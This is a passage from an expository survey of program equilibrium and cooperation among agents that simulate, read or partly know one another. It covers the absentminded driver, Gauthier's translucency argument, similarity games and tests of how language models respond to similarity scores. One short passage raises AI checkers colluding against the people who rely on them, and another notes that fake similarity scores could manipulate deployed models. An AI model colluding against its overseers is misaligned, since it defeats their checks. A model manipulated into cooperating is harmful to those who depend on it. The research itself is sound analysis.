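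Filan worried that players would need to coordinate too much, since there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the method. If players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

Without a shared list, each program simulates its own history. One program's history may include a defection that another's lacks, as in Cooper and colleagues' example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one tries to run off with the gold, she gets 14 and the other two get nothing, unless they both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

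Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. In each of the other two programs' simulations, she defects with probability 3/4, independently of the other program's simulations and of what she really does, so she defects in both with probability only 9/16. If they respond by hiring lawyers, she averages 10.75. If they run off with gold instead, she still averages about 10.66. Since no punishment brings her down to 10, these programs can't sustain full cooperation. With a shared list, both of the others would simulate the same defection and hire lawyers together.

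More generally, if a player departs from the plan with probability q and each of the others independently punishes her with probability q, she must not gain by departing. Cooper and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for an equilibrium without shared randomness, and that a slightly stricter version is sufficient.

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition easily. Row gains q by defecting with probability q, but Column's response lowers her payoff by nearly 2q when ε is small. Each player's payoff is also a sum of separate effects, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. For games with this property, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness. Any pair of payoffs above 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be reached in equilibrium for some ε, including the unequal split of 2.25 for Row and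 1.5 for Column.

Other two-player games are harder. Suppose Row has 3, which she can keep or send to Column, doubling it to 6. Column's program keeps all 6 with probability g, and otherwise returns 4 and keeps 2. Row's program simulates Column's once and sends the money only if the simulated run returns 4. Column then averages (1 − g)(2 + 4g). At g = 0.1 this is 2.16, more than the 2 she gets by always returning 4.

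Row can prevent this by running Column's program twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if both results are fair. Column then averages (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is 1.94 at g = 0.1 and below 2 for every positive g. The two runs don't set off ever more simulations, because Column can submit a program that is always fair and never simulates Row's.

Such schemes can't guarantee that the pirates cooperate, however. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no equilibrium makes cooperation certain if the pirates' programs use one another only by running them. (The proof excludes programs that run forever as a punishment.) Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, can sustain certain cooperation. Exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve is still unknown.

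### Recursive joint simulation

The players could all watch the same simulation instead of coordinating separate ones. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates the players' situation and shows them the result before they move.

A single simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation. If the simulated players have no device of their own, a player who sees a simulation knows that she is real. Her move can't affect what the other player sees, so she defects.

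Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated players watch a further simulation before moving, and the players in that simulation watch another, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, the players at that level move immediately. The players one level above see those moves and then make their own, and this repeats up to the real players. Only the real players' moves determine the payoffs, and the simulated players care only about those payoffs.

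The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game and reality to the last. The probability of exactly n simulations is pⁿ(1 − p). In a repeated game with discount factor δ, round n + 1 carries a share δⁿ(1 − δ) of the total weight. If p = δ, the two are equal, so any strategies produce the same expected payoffs in both games when the repeated game's payoffs are averaged using these weights. Kovarik and colleagues call the games strategically equivalent. The folk theorem carries over for any number of players, along with its unfair equilibria, such as one where a player must accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

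The grim trigger shows how this looks to a player. Suppose Row has seen only cooperation in the simulations below her. However many there were, the probability that she is real is 1 − p. If she is real, defecting gains her 1. If she is simulated, the players above her will see the defection and defect too, which reduces her real payoff from 2 to 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

p × 1 ≥ (1 − p) × 1,

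that is, when p is at least 1/2. This is the threshold for δ in the repeated game. With p = 0.9, Row has only a 10% chance of being real, so defecting gains her 0.1 and costs her 0.9 on average.

### Agents that can't tell whether they are simulated

The calculation fails if Row knows which level she is on. She would cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality, as would Column, so the simulations would not show how either would really act. If the device always ran the same number of simulations, say ten, a player who saw ten would know she was real, just as a player in a finitely repeated game knows when she has reached the last round.

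Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simulation could in principle pass for reality to a computer program, because the program receives only a stream of bits, which could be the same in both cases. They are answering the objection that no simulation could ever do so, perhaps because a simulated mind would not be conscious and a real one would know that it was. They take more seriously the practical difficulty of making a simulation convincing. In their example, Alice and Bob authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in earlier simulations and outputs a number. She can easily hide from these programs which run will count. But if the programs had to make the donations from real bank accounts, she would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

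So far the players have had no say in whether the device runs. Kovarik and colleagues also let them refuse to run it, and deter this by having the other players punish anyone who refuses. This creates a complication, because a player may have to decide at several levels in the same game whether to simulate, without remembering that she has already decided.

### The absentminded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known problem of this kind in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A motorway has two junctions that look the same, and a driver who reaches the second won't remember whether he has already passed the first. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) gives the payoffs as 0 for leaving at the first junction, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for passing both.

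He would like to leave at the second junction, but he can't follow a plan that treats the two differently. Always leaving gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. If he continues with probability c at each junction, his expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c², which peaks at 4/3 when c = 2/3. An agent who acts alone and forgets nothing never does strictly better by randomising, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out.

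The dispute is over what he should do when he reaches a junction. Under this plan he always reaches the first and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might put the probability of being at the first at 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders, and assumes that whatever he chooses will apply at both junctions. His expected payoff is

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

which is highest at c = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect and his preferences haven't changed.

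Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry rejected this reasoning in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They argued that the driver controls only what he does at the present junction and should take his behaviour at the other junction as given. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) calls this approach "modified multi-selves". Suppose he continues at the other junction with probability 2/3. Continuing now is then worth 2 instead of 0 if he is at the first junction, and 1 instead of 4 if he is at the second. He is at the first with probability 3/5, so the expected gain from continuing is 3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0, and he has no reason to depart from his plan.

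| Chance of continuing | Before setting out | At a junction, choosing for both | At a junction, choosing only for this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The last column shows whether each plan passes the test for an equilibrium among selves, which changes one choice while holding the others fixed. Only the plan to continue with probability 2/3 passes here.

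The third column shows a gain from switching to 1/3 only because it changes the driver's behaviour without updating his belief about which junction he is at. There is a case for changing the plan at both junctions, since he can't tell them apart and any argument that persuades him at one should persuade him at the other. But if he followed the new plan at both, he would reach the second only a third of the time, and the probability of being at the first would be 3/4. The value of the new plan would then fall from 1.8 to 1.5, which is less than the 1.6 from keeping the old one.

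Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer also relies on a particular belief about which junction the driver is at. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule that assigns a probability to each whole journey, then divides that probability equally among the junctions the journey passes. Under this rule, the probability of being at the first junction is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3. For a driver who controls only his present choice, continuing for certain would then be worth 5/3 and keeping to the plan 14/9, so he would abandon the plan after all. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) suggests that distinguishing the story from its formal model might resolve the dilemma.

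The dispute does not affect the cooperation threshold for joint simulation. A player choosing whether to cooperate has seen the simulations below her, and their number differs at every level, so she never faces the same choice twice. Kovarik and colleagues show that both rules for assigning beliefs then give the same probabilities. The rules can differ only on the earlier decision of whether to simulate.

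### Simulating a program that searches for proofs

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the ε-grounded FairBot, which relies on simulation, and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. The proof-based program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so PA proves □B → A.
2. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program, so PA proves A → B.
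3. Together these give □B → B, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B.
4. The proof-based program finds this proof and cooperates, and the simulating program either copies it or cooperates anyway.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation would lead the other program to cooperate, and step 2 provides one directly.

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, but the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects against the simulating program, and PrudentBot's owner gets 1 + 2ε while the other player gets 1 − ε. Oesterheld's slightly modified PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is no more than 1 − ε, the modified PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other.

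With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. ε can be as high as 2/3 with Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and as high as 1/2 with the payoffs used here. The identical-copy program is still incompatible with all of them.

The proofs assume unlimited searches, which a simulating program could never run to the end, so in practice it would have to simulate a bounded search such as DupocBot's. Oesterheld treats the length limit as minor because Critch had shown that two bounded searchers can still cooperate. The simulation could still take a lot of computation, because whenever the simulating program doesn't cooperate outright, it has to run its partner's entire proof search before it can move.

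## Cooperation when players know each other only in part

A program that reads or runs its partner's code can predict exactly how that partner will act. People can seldom predict each other so precisely, and most programs can't either. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even an imperfect ability to tell cooperators from defectors can make cooperation worthwhile.

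### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her at the time, so she defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she believes is another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. McClennen notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that she also insists on fair terms, but mutual cooperation is fair here because both players get a payoff of 2.

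Gauthier calls people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. His argument uses three numbers:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, cooperates and gets 0.

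All other meetings end in mutual defection, which pays 1. Compared with that, mutual cooperation gains a player 1, falling victim to a defector costs her 1, and exploiting a cooperator gains her 2. The average payoffs are therefore:

constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better if rp is greater than 2rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by rq gives

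p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

For example, if p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones when they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, they average 1.3 and straightforward ones average 1.2. If they make up only a fifth, they average 1 and straightforward ones average 1.08. If they are one in ten, the ratio has to exceed 11 for them to do better, and it has to exceed 2 even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser.

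Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model, which could happen if only one of two constrained maximisers recognised the other. With the payoffs used here, such accidents don't change either player's expected payoff if each recognises the other independently with probability p. The player who cooperates alone loses 1 but the other gains 2, so each still expects 1 + p from the meeting.

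Franssen mainly objects that the argument fails as an account of strategic choice. It treats r as given, which suits one newcomer joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. When nobody else is a constrained maximiser, becoming one brings 1 − q instead of 1, so no one in a population of straightforward maximisers has a reason to change.

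### Binmore's objection

Ken Binmore calls Gauthier's argument the fallacy of the transparent disposition. He doubts its assumptions that people can choose a disposition and stick to it, and that others can see which one they have chosen.

His first doubt is the one critics raise about McClennen's resolute chooser. Once a constrained maximiser has convinced her partner that she will cooperate, she would gain 1 by defecting, and Gauthier hasn't explained why she shouldn't.

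The second doubt is that a defector may learn to pass for a constrained maximiser, so that the others trust her as often as they trust each other. She then averages 1 + 2rp, which is 1.8 in the example where half the population is constrained, while the constrained maximisers average 1.3. As more defectors learn to do this, q rises towards p and the ratio p/q falls towards 1. At that ratio, constrained maximisation can't do better than defection, whatever its share of the population.

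Gauthier replies to the second doubt that dispositions need only be visible enough to satisfy the inequality. He adds that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better judges of character, because the disposition benefits them only if they can recognise each other. But defectors have just as good a reason to become better at hiding their disposition. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank also argued that emotions such as guilt are hard to fake and may have evolved because they make people attractive partners. This would explain how a disposition could be visible, but it means accepting that people don't choose it.

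Binmore seems right that Gauthier hasn't shown it is rational to cooperate after winning a partner's trust. The inequality still describes which dispositions do well, however people acquire them. It also applies to programs, whose owners really can choose a disposition and fix it in advance.

### Plans that may leak

Even if a player's character is hard to read, her plan may leak before the others act. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) describe two firms that are each deciding, in discussions with their boards, whether to sue the other. Either firm may hear of the other's discussions and respond. Each firm gains 1 if it sues and loses 2 if it is sued, so the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here with every payoff lowered by 2.

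Suppose Row plans to cooperate and expects Column to do the same. She believes that if she defected instead, Column would find out with probability ε and defect too. Defecting is then worth 1 × ε + 3(1 − ε), or 3 − 2ε. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better when ε is above 1/2. The grim trigger and joint simulation had the same threshold, because there too a player who defected gained 1 if the other still cooperated and lost 1 if the other defected as well.

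Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, allow for doubt about whether Column will cooperate in the first place. If Row gives this a probability of β, cooperating is worth 2β. Defecting is worth 1 if it leaks and 1 + 2β if it doesn't, or 1 + 2β(1 − ε) on average. Cooperating is better when

ε × β > 1/2.

With β = 0.8, ε has to be above 0.625 for Row to cooperate. If Row thinks Column is more likely to defect than to cooperate, she won't cooperate even if a leak is certain.

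In the general version of this condition, εβ times the benefit to the partner must exceed the cost to the cooperator. The model therefore predicts more cooperation when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller, as experimenters have found. However, most of those experiments were anonymous, so players could not detect each other's plans. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where faces and gossip do reveal plans. They cite Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can read them and, when lying, how easily others can detect their lies. This evidence supports the model as a description of behaviour, but it also implies that some people cooperate because of a mistaken belief about how well others can read them.

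In Halpern and Pass's general theory, a player's rational choice depends on what she believes would happen if she changed her strategy. Game theorists usually assume that the other players would carry on as before. Under that assumption, players defect if they share a belief in each other's rationality. Without it, the theory rules out a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff from some alternative. Cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so this test doesn't rule out cooperation. It doesn't rule out defection either.

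The test is more decisive in other games. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 earns exactly 1, while naming any other number earns at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Naming 2 then earns 2, while naming any higher number earns at least 2.5, and the same reasoning continues until only 10 is left.

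Halpern and Pass don't treat leaks as moves in the game, partly because a response to a leak could itself leak, and so on without end. They describe only the beliefs the players end up with. For these beliefs to be correct, Column must be able to react no matter how late Row changes her mind. If Row could switch too late for Column to respond, she would gain 1 by switching, just as in the last round of a finitely repeated game.

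### Similarity games

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study players who learn only one number about each other. Each player submits a policy, a rule that picks a move based on this number, which measures how much the two policies differ. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might infer it from signs such as a shared code base.

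In the main example, each player submits only a threshold. Her policy cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold, and defects otherwise. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn independently for each policy and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If Row submits 1/2 and Column 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Row's policy then cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and Column's cooperates if its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

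If both submit 1, the gap is zero and the measured difference never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. Now suppose Row lowers her threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2:

1. The gap is now x, and both policies observe x plus noise.
2. Column's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − x.
3. Row's policy has a lower threshold as well as a larger difference to tolerate. It cooperates if its noise is at most 1 − 2x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
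4. Row's own cooperation costs her 1 and Column's brings her 2. She therefore saves 2x and loses 2x, and her payoff is still 2.

Lowering the threshold slightly therefore leaves Row's average payoff unchanged. With a threshold of 1/2, Row's policy always defects and Column's cooperates half the time, so Row averages 2 as before. Below 1/2, Row's policy can't defect any more often but Column's does, so Row gets less than 2. Raising the threshold above 1 also lowers her payoff, because it widens the gap without making her own policy defect.

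It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1, but a fragile one. If Row lowers her threshold by 0.1, she loses nothing, while Column's payoff falls from 2 to 1.7. The equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who changes her threshold alone ends up worse off, only if mutual cooperation is worth more than 2. For example, if the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, Row would lose x by lowering her threshold by x.

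Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium, so full cooperation isn't the only one. If both are 0.6, each policy cooperates 60% of the time and each player's average payoff is 1.6. If both are 0 or less, the policies always defect.

The shape of the noise also affects how often the policies can cooperate. If the noise has a single peak and can take any value, then with these payoffs the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak. Noise that follows a bell curve falls above its peak half the time, so the policies can cooperate at most half the time, and each player gets at most 1.5.

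### What a measure of similarity can support

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. A pair of strategies can be the outcome of an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives both players at least their minmax values. The proof adapts Tennenholtz's construction, but the measure compares the policies instead of the policies doing so themselves. The measure is 0 if the players submit exactly the two intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy makes its assigned move at 0 and punishes the other player at 1.

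This construction can support unequal outcomes. For example, Column can always cooperate while Row cooperates two-thirds of the time, which gives Row a payoff of about 2.33 and Column 1.33. But for this to work, the measure has to rate two different policies as similar and a policy as different from its own copy, so it can hardly be called a measure of similarity.

A second theorem excludes such measures. It requires that the measure treat the players symmetrically and that no policy look more similar to another than an exact copy would. A player must also be able to make her policy look as different as possible from the other's, whatever move she wants it to make. The theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better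 for one player and at least as good for the other. This is mainly because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

Similarity games therefore avoid part of the problem of choosing an equilibrium. In a program game, Row could hold out for a program that gave her 2.5 and Column 1, but in a similarity game with a reasonable measure of similarity, the players gain nothing from such a demand. They still have to avoid mutual defection, which is an equilibrium under any measure.

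Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether learning programs could find the cooperative equilibria by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, in which each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. All 26 runs from random starting points ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The initial training was necessary because a policy that cooperates only with similar policies gains nothing until it plays against another of the same kind.

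### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial knowledge more generally than a single number can, using a transparency map, which assigns to each program the belief that an opponent will have about it. Each program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of its opponent's code. The game is an ordinary program game if the map always gives probability 1 to the true program, and the list gives no information about the opponent if the map assigns the same belief to every program.

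Between these extremes, cooperation depends on whether a player can change what her program does without changing what her opponent learns. Row has undetectable deviations if, for any program she submits, any belief it receives and any move she might want, some other program would make that move and look the same to Column. For example, suppose each program learns only which company made its opponent, and every company sells one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each player can then switch between the two unnoticed.

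Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs are exactly those of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take any such equilibrium, and find Row's best reply to the move that Column's program makes.
2. Row can submit a program that makes this best reply and looks the same to Column's program as her old one.
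3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Row would therefore gain unless she was already making her best reply. The same is true of Column, so their moves are an equilibrium of the original game.
5. Conversely, if two moves are an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium too.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is left. Binmore's mimic can deviate without being detected, and the theorem shows why this is so damaging. Knowing more about each other doesn't help the players cooperate if none of what they know depends on what they will do.

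Testing a program in advance has the same weakness. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those and defects on all others. Tests can deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game, which joint simulation also required.

### How much transparency is enough

The theorem does not settle what happens when players can detect only some deviations. Duclaux and colleagues explored this case with a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the programs that always cooperate or always defect. Their payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection was worse than in the version used here. Each program had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for instance, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it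 knew the opponent's identity.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removed. They used two families of maps, one in which programs were easier to mistake for each other if they behaved similarly, and one in which they were easier to mistake if their code was similar. At each level of transparency, they worked out the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

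At a caution level of 0.5, a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 with the behaviour-based maps and 0.07 with the code-based maps. More cautious programs needed more transparency. With the behaviour-based maps and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency.

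Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling. At full transparency, all populations ended up cooperating. Some consisted entirely of DupocBot, but most also contained programs that always cooperate and programs that cooperate with any program that cooperates with those unconditional cooperators.

A threshold as low as 0.07, at which very little knowledge is enough, applies only to programs willing to cooperate on even odds. At low caution, a program can cooperate with an opponent that defects, so DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation. The numbers also depend on the library and on two pairings that remain undecided. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot doesn't find its proof in those pairings. If it does, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

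Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds because cooperation isn't always welcome. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, cooperation may mean colluding against the people who rely on them. A designer might then want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Telling language models how similar their partner is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate with partners they believe to be similar. They gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told each to maximise its own points. In the prompt, they also gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions, and told it that its partner would see the same score. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

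Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The scores had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises to 100% over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% for a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
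| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. A simple calculation predicts roughly this. If the score s is the chance that the partner makes the same choice, and the partner otherwise defects, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Philosophers dispute whether one's own choice can be evidence about a partner's in this way. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and chose the dominant move, defection, even at 100%.

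The calculation also predicted what happened when the payoffs changed. When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 5 or 10, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10% respectively, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%. The calculation can't explain the effect of the prompt's wording. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as percentages of difference, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%.

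Kundu and colleagues also tested five of the models on four other games. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. A score of 50% gives less reason to cooperate when there are two partners, because if each follows independently, both follow only a quarter of the time. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, the models often cooperated without a score, and their behaviour changed mainly when scores were low.

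Similarity is less useful when players need to act differently. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that know they are playing a copy of themselves do better in some games that reward matching moves. In games where the two players should choose different moves, the same knowledge can lead both copies to choose the same move, because it doesn't help either copy decide which role to take.

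### Whether the score means anything

If the measure in a similarity game carries no real information about the policies, the only equilibria are those of the original game, and a player who cooperates because of the measure can be exploited. Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models distinguish informative measures from uninformative ones by telling them that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were existing tests of knowledge, values or personality, one was a set of similar dilemmas, and two were sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls.

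The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to scores based on random sequences, and only DeepSeek and Gemma were mostly unaffected by them. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

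Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and let them play. When the score was the rate at which two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, the score was so low that the models almost always defected, and the average payoff was 1.02. Scores based on moral dilemmas and personality questions gave average payoffs of 1.73 and 1.71. When the models instead estimated their similarity from each other's answers and reasoning on the exam, their estimates were much higher than the rate of matching answers, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

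An average of 1.73 is 73% of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports comparable figures for other arrangements, averaged over four dilemmas and a slightly different set of models. The models got 7% of the way with no arrangement, 59% when they played repeatedly, and 80% when they could sign contracts to compensate each other.

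Repetition and contracts change what a player gains by defecting, but a similarity score does so only if the partner's behaviour varies with it. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use an invented score to manipulate models already in use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who got such a model to cooperate by giving it a false similarity score of 90% could defect and take 3, leaving the model with 0.

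## Learning to predict others and oneself

A similarity score gives a player information about her partner before they play. In a repeated game she can also learn from what her partner does, but the partner is also learning about her and may act differently as a result. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which both players still learn to predict each other correctly.

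### A prior with a grain of truth

The theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which the players see every past move and discount later rounds. It assumes the following about each player:

- She knows her own payoffs, but needn't know anyone else's.
- She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the other players' strategies for the whole game. She updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to what she currently believes.
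- Her prior contains a grain of truth. In a two-player game, this means that Row's prior gives some probability α above 0 to the strategy Column is actually using. It doesn't matter how small α is or how Row divides the rest.

With probability 1, each player's predictions of future play then become arbitrarily accurate, and the players eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If Column randomises, Row learns the probabilities of Column's moves, not the moves themselves.

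The proof first shows that Row can't go on making bad predictions, then builds an equilibrium around what she has learned:

1. Let μ be the true probability of Column's moves so far, given Row's own moves, and let β be the probability that Row's prior gave them. Because of the grain of truth, β is always at least αμ.
2. Whenever Row's prediction differs from the truth, β tends to shrink relative to μ. It can't shrink below αμ, so her errors have a limited total. Measured by the logarithm of μ/β, the expected total is at most ln(1/α).
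3. Row eventually predicts Column's play accurately and plays a best reply to her prediction. She may still be wrong about how Column would respond to moves that Row never makes.
4. Now change Column's strategy so that it responds to those moves as Row expects, and change Row's strategy in the same way. Play hardly changes, and each strategy is now almost a best reply to the other.

For example, if α is 0.01, the total in step 2 is at most 4.6. Each round in which Row's probability for Column's move is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to that total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 230.

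Step 4 is the reason the theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Row and Column may both cooperate forever because each wrongly believes the other is playing a grim trigger. Both would actually forgive a defection, but neither learns this about the other because neither ever defects.

Nachbar points out that Kalai and Lehrer also proved the result under a weaker condition, called absolute continuity. Under this condition, each player's beliefs must give positive probability to any set of histories that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies.

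### Best replies that fall outside the set

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the condition is easy to meet. Each strategy cooperates until a particular round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes the grim trigger, which defects only after the other player does. If Row is sure that Column's strategy is in this set, Row's best reply is too, whatever probabilities she gives the strategies in it. The same is true of Column. As long as neither prior rules out any of these strategies, both have a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

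This no longer holds when tit for tat is added to the set. Suppose δ = 0.9, and Row thinks Column is playing tit for tat with probability 0.2 and, with probability 0.8, a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects. Row's best plan is to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. If Column cooperates in round 2, she must be playing tit for tat, so Row cooperates from round 3 on, accepting a payoff of 0 in that round. If Column defects in round 2, Row keeps defecting. This plan is worth about 12.66 to Row, and no strategy in the enlarged set is worth more than 12.08.

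Row's strategy is now one that Column's prior rules out. Column could add it to the strategies she considers possible, but her own best reply may then become a strategy that Row hasn't considered. If Row adds that strategy, Row's best reply may change again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player is using.

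### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that a wide class of sets can't solve this problem. He calls the strategies in each player's set "conventional", and supposes that she uses one of them if it is as good as any other strategy. He asks whether two requirements can hold together:

- *Prediction*: whichever conventional strategies the players use, each player learns to predict the play.
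- *Optimisation*: each player has a conventional strategy that is a best reply to her beliefs.

If they did, Kalai and Lehrer's result would take the players to equilibrium without anyone having to assume that their beliefs were in equilibrium from the start. To keep such assumptions from slipping in through the choice of strategies, Nachbar requires the sets to be neutral, which means that:

1. They don't depend on the payoffs.
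2. They treat the two players alike, and don't depend on the names of the moves.
3. If a strategy is in the set, so are trivial variants of it, such as one that swaps two moves.
4. Giving a player more moves doesn't remove any strategies from her set.
5. For every strategy that randomises, the set includes one that doesn't, and that only makes moves the first one might have made.

The theorem applies to two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant move, one that is always at least as good as any other. If a player has no more moves than her opponent and is impatient enough, then for any neutral sets, no belief of hers satisfies both requirements. In many games, this is true however patient she is. The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is dominant.

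It does cover Matching Pennies at every discount factor. In that game, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, and each averages 0. The proof runs as follows:

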